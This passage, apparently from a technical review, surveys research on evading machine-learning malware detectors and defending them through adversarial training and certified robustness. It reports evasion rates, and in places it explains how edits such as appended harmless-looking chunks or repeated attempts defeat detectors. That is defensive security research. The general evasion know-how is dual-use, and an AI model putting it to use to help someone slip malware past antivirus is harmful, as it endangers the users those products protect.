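Many published success rates are for evading a single static model. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) used five attack programs to alter two large collections of Windows malware. They targeted a decision-tree model trained on data from 2018. Of the files the model originally flagged, 98.35% in one collection and 92.20% in the other had at least one altered version that evaded it.

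The older model was an easy target. At the threshold Košťál and Jureček used, it flagged only 42.1% of the first collection before any edits, while the newer EMBER2024 model flagged 97.6%. The attack programs had much less success against the newer model. Some edits also made files easier to detect. In the first collection, the older model flagged the altered versions of 3,001 files whose originals it had cleared. Košťál and Jureček did not test whether the altered files still worked.

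They also submitted files to VirusTotal, which scanned them with 70 antivirus engines. Some engines missed many of the altered files, but most of the ten leading products resisted well. This test may understate the protection customers get, because the versions on VirusTotal can lack features such as cloud-based analysis of behaviour.

An attack that succeeds against one model can do poorly against others, according to earlier results that Košťál and Jureček report. The attack by Kozák and colleagues evaded its target model 53.84% of the time, but it evaded a raw-byte network only 11.41% of the time and commercial products 2.31% of the time on average. Choosing the edits at random worked better against the commercial products, at 11.65%. The attack had apparently learned the peculiarities of its target model. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* cites a 2023 study in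 which the best combination of two attack programs evaded leading products 15.9% of the time.

Other results are less reassuring. According to its creators, one attack program achieved evasion rates of 92.63% and 98.52% against two commercial products. Evasion rates for commercial antivirus can therefore differ by a factor of forty, depending on the attack, the products and their settings.

A complete product may also monitor what a program does. An edit that preserves behaviour does not evade this monitoring, because a detector that uses only recorded actions must classify the altered file the same way as the original if their recorded actions are the same. The attacker also has to change the recorded actions, by adding some or concealing them.

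Tsingenopoulos and colleagues evaded a model that classifies reports of program behaviour and is part of a widely known commercial antivirus. They assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the model, and changed entries in the reports, such as file names. With up to 1,000 changes, 73.8% of the attacks succeeded, and ten changes were often enough. However, they attacked the model in isolation from the rest of the antivirus, and mostly altered the reports instead of the programs.

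Suppose, for illustration, that half of all variants still work, 90% evade the static detector, and 10% evade the behaviour monitor. If these chances are independent, 4.5% of variants work and evade both. Ten attempts then produce at least one success about 37% of the time, and fifty attempts about 90%. Adding the behaviour monitor to the static detector makes success much rarer, but it does not stop an attacker who can make unlimited attempts unnoticed. On a victim's computer, however, each failure may raise an alarm and leave a sample for the antivirus company to study.

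### Training detectors on edited malware

The standard defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, which adds correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training data. Making such examples for a detector that judges malware by its behaviour would mean building and running a new file for every trial edit.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues calculated how long this would take. In each of 15 rounds of training, their method makes between 50,000 and 200,000 changes, and a full test would run a program for 150 seconds after every change. The total time in hours is

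T = m × i × 150/3,600,

where m is the number of changes per round and i is the number of rounds. The result is between 31,250 and 125,000 hours, or roughly 3.6 to 14.3 years. They put the average at seven years on their equipment. If the work could be divided evenly among 100 times as many machines, it would take less than a month, but it would still require the same total amount of computing.

They worked on recorded behaviour instead, which cut the average to 45 hours. They ran 26,200 harmless and malicious programs once each and summarised what each program did in 13 lists, such as the files it read or the commands it executed. A search program then edited these summaries under rules meant to allow only what a real altered program could produce. It could add entries to any list and replace entries in any list except the one for Windows functions, where a replacement might break the program.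 It could not remove entries, since that would generally require the source code. If it renamed a file in one list, it had to rename the file everywhere else.

Without adversarial training, attacks with up to 2,000 changes succeeded 80.2% of the time. Training on examples made by following the gradient lowered the success rate only to 71.8%, because many of those examples described behavior that no real program could have. Training on the rule-bound summaries lowered it to 1.6%, even though Tsingenopoulos and colleagues trained a new attacker from scratch for the final test. Accuracy on unaltered programs rose slightly, from 99.0% to 99.1%.

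This method exploits an advantage that defenders have over attackers, who need a working program. A defender needs only a record that a working program could have produced. But the protection depends on the rules being right, and they do not allow for an attacker removing actions, which someone with the source code could do. The malware also came from only three families and ran without a network connection, so the results may not hold for more varied malware.

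*Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* tested how many rounds of retraining a static detector needs. It covered three malware families separately and used the same attack program for the training examples and the final test.

| Malware family | Evasion rate before retraining | After one round | After repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.83% | 6.25% | 0% |
| Strab | 77.36% | 45.28% | 1.89% |
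| DCRat | 96.00% | 90.00% | 0% |

One round of retraining stopped most attacks for one malware family but had almost no effect for another. When the attacker could respond to the retrained detector, it found new weaknesses, which the defender had to include in the next round. Accuracy on unaltered files did not fall, and for the Strab family it rose from 90% to 98%.

The study used small samples of 250 malicious and 250 harmless files per family, and its percentages are consistent with test sets of about 50 malicious files each. Even if none of 50 files evades a detector, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true evasion rate extends to about 7%. The results also don't show how the detectors would perform against a different attack program.

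Retraining raw-byte networks on edited files takes a lot of computation, even without checking that the files still work. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) compared 30 static detectors but left out adversarial training because of the computation it requires. The fastest earlier method they found took 5.7 days to make three passes over fewer than 300,000 files, about half the size of their own training set, and the slowest took months.

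Rullo avoids files altogether by creating artificial examples from a trained network's internal numbers. With fifty such examples per malware family, the network caught 558 of 570 new variants, up from 510. The false-alarm rate also rose, from below 1% to between 1% and 8%. Among 100,000 harmless files, there could be up to 8,000 false alarms instead of fewer than 1,000, which few users would accept.

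### Detectors whose verdict provably cannot change

Adversarial training gives no assurance about edits that nobody has tried. A certified detector comes with a proof that its verdict on a file will stay the same under every edit in a stated class. The proof covers edited files whether or not they still work, so nobody has to decide whether the edited program behaves the same as the original, which is undecidable in general.

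Gimenez and colleagues build such a detector from features that the attacker can increase but not decrease. Write P ≤ P′ if the attacker's available edits can turn program P into P′. Their proof needs two conditions:

1. If P ≤ P′, no feature of P′ is lower than the same feature of P.
2. If no feature falls, the detector's score does not fall.

If P scores above the threshold, every P′ that the attacker can make from it must also score above the threshold. This guarantee holds for any number of edits.

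The toy detector from earlier sections shows both the guarantee and its cost. Its original formula subtracted points for borrowed functions, so adding functions could lower the score. Suppose that the new formula is

score = 0.1 × length + 0.05 × functions − 6.

The adding program, which is 48 kilobytes long and has 30 borrowed functions, scores 0.3, so the detector flags it. If someone adds a function and the file grows to 49 kilobytes, the score rises to 0.45. Adding more material can't bring the score below zero. But the detector also flags every program longer than 60 kilobytes, including many harmless ones. It can't treat any feature as evidence that a program is harmless, because an attacker could add that feature to malware.

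Once one of these detectors flags a file, no combination of the permitted edits can evade it, so the empty set that Rullo describes as possible is certain for those edits. The proof does not cover an attacker who can recompile the program with fewer functions, because that change is not among the permitted edits.

Another method, randomised smoothing, takes a vote among damaged copies of a file. *RS-Del* (2023) deletes bytes at random, classifies what is left, and repeats this many times. Its guarantee covers a limited number of inserted, deleted or substituted bytes. To see why, suppose that each byte has a 99% chance of deletion and that 95% of the damaged copies of a file count as malicious. If someone changes r bytes, all of the changed bytes disappear with probability 0.99^r, and the damaged copy then looks just like one from the original file. The edit can therefore lower the malicious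 share of the vote by at most 1 − 0.99^r. A majority is certain to remain as long as

0.95 − (1 − 0.99^r) > 0.5,

which holds for up to 59 changed bytes. In practice, the detector estimates the 95% from a sample of copies, so the guarantee holds only with a stated level of confidence.

For an attacker who can add thousands of bytes without harming the program, 59 is small. The guarantee covers only edits up to a limited size, and a size limit suits pictures better than programs.

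Other detectors divide the file into chunks, classify each one and follow the majority. If the detector labels nine of twelve chunks malicious, an edit confined to two chunks leaves at least seven malicious votes, so the verdict can't change. But adding ten chunks that look harmless would change the verdict, because harmless votes would outnumber malicious ones thirteen to nine.

All of these guarantees concern whether a verdict stays the same, not whether it was correct. If a detector misses a malware file before any editing, its proof does not help. A certified detector can also keep flagging a harmless program after every permitted edit, as the toy detector does with the adding program.

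### What the guarantees cost

Gimenez and colleagues chose 40 features that an attacker without the source code would find hard to reduce. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 50%. On these features, a decision-tree model with no guarantee had an AUC of 92.3%, and a certified one had an AUC of 76.2%.

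They also ran eight attacks on 200 malware files that each detector had flagged. None succeeded against the certified model, and only 1% of the files evaded the uncertified one. Most of the protection in this test therefore came from the choice of features. Certification eliminated the remaining 1% and also covers permitted edits that no one tested, but it lowered AUC by 16 percentage points.

Gimenez and colleagues prove that this loss is not inevitable. Any detector that resists a given set of edits can be rewritten as a transformation of the features followed by a score that never falls when the transformed features rise. A good robust detector, if one exists, could therefore take this form without losing accuracy. The proof doesn't show how to find the transformation. They trained a neural network to learn one from examples of attacks, and it reached an AUC of 93.0% and resisted 96.0%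 of the attacks, but it isn't guaranteed to resist edits unlike those in the examples.

Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, report almost no loss of accuracy. Their detector makes 50 altered copies of a file's feature list, hiding some groups of features and adding random noise to others, and takes a vote over the copies. The certificate covers any edited file whose feature list is within a certain distance of the original's. In their illustration, 90 of 100 votes are for "malicious". To allow for sampling error, they treat the true share as at least 0.78, and a standard formula then gives a distance of about 0.23.

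Many features are counts, so adding one section or function changes a count by 1. Unless the detector rescales these features, that single edit exceeds a distance of 0.23. The formula also comes from work on detectors that add noise to every input value. Giri and colleagues add noise to only some values and give no separate proof for that case. Their experiments don't provide much evidence about resistance to real edits either. When a tool rewrote malware by replacing instructions, the uncertified model still detected 99.80% of the files and the certified model detected 99.86%. The two models differed clearly only after Giri and colleagues added artificial noise to the feature lists, and the resulting lists need not correspond to any actual program.

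Ponte and colleagues provide a fairer comparison because they trained all 30 detectors on the same files. They measured ordinary performance by the F1 score, which combines the share of malware that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. The table shows their results for one network that reads only the first 100 kilobytes of a file, alongside those of the other two studies.

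| Detector | Edits that the guarantee covers | Without guarantee | With guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gimenez and colleagues, decision trees | Any number, if no feature falls | AUC 92.3% | AUC 76.2% |
| Giri and colleagues, decision trees | Small changes in feature values | Accuracy 99.75% | Accuracy 99.81% |
| Giri and colleagues, raw-byte network | Small changes in the numbers that represent bytes | Accuracy 98.70% | Accuracy 98.33% |
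| Ponte and colleagues, random deletion | A limited number of changed, added or removed bytes | F1 0.97 | F1 0.98 |
| Ponte and colleagues, random masking | A limited number of changed bytes | F1 0.97 | F1 0.67 |
| Ponte and colleagues, fixed-size chunks | Changes to a limited number of chunks | F1 0.97 | F1 0.96 |

The three studies used different files and measures, so only the two figures within a row are comparable. Adding a guarantee reduced performance greatly in two of the studies and hardly at all in the third. One of the two large reductions came from the guarantee by Gimenez and colleagues, the only one here that allows an unlimited number of edits.

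Random deletion had little effect on accuracy but made detection very slow, because the detector classifies 100 damaged copies of every file. The speed scores that Ponte and colleagues report imply an average of about three seconds per file, compared with about 0.02 seconds for the ordinary network. Calculating the guarantee would have required around 4,000 copies per file, which was more than they could run.

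They then tested all the detectors on altered versions of 5,000 malware files, with edits ranging from a few replaced bytes to megabytes of added data. A detector that caught every altered version would score 1. An ordinary decision-tree model scored 0.80 and the ordinary 100-kilobyte network scored 0.79. The best certified detector, the one whose F1 score had fallen to 0.67, scored 0.62.

This doesn't contradict the proofs, because the larger edits were far outside the classes that the guarantees cover. Material copied from harmless programs could cause many of the damaged copies or chunks to be classified as harmless, which could change the result of the vote. The ordinary network may have done well partly because it reads only the first 100 kilobytes, which leaves out much of what the attacks added. The test even favoured the certified detectors, because it used only files that Ponte and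 colleagues had designed to fool other models. Attacking the certified detectors directly would have taken too much computing.
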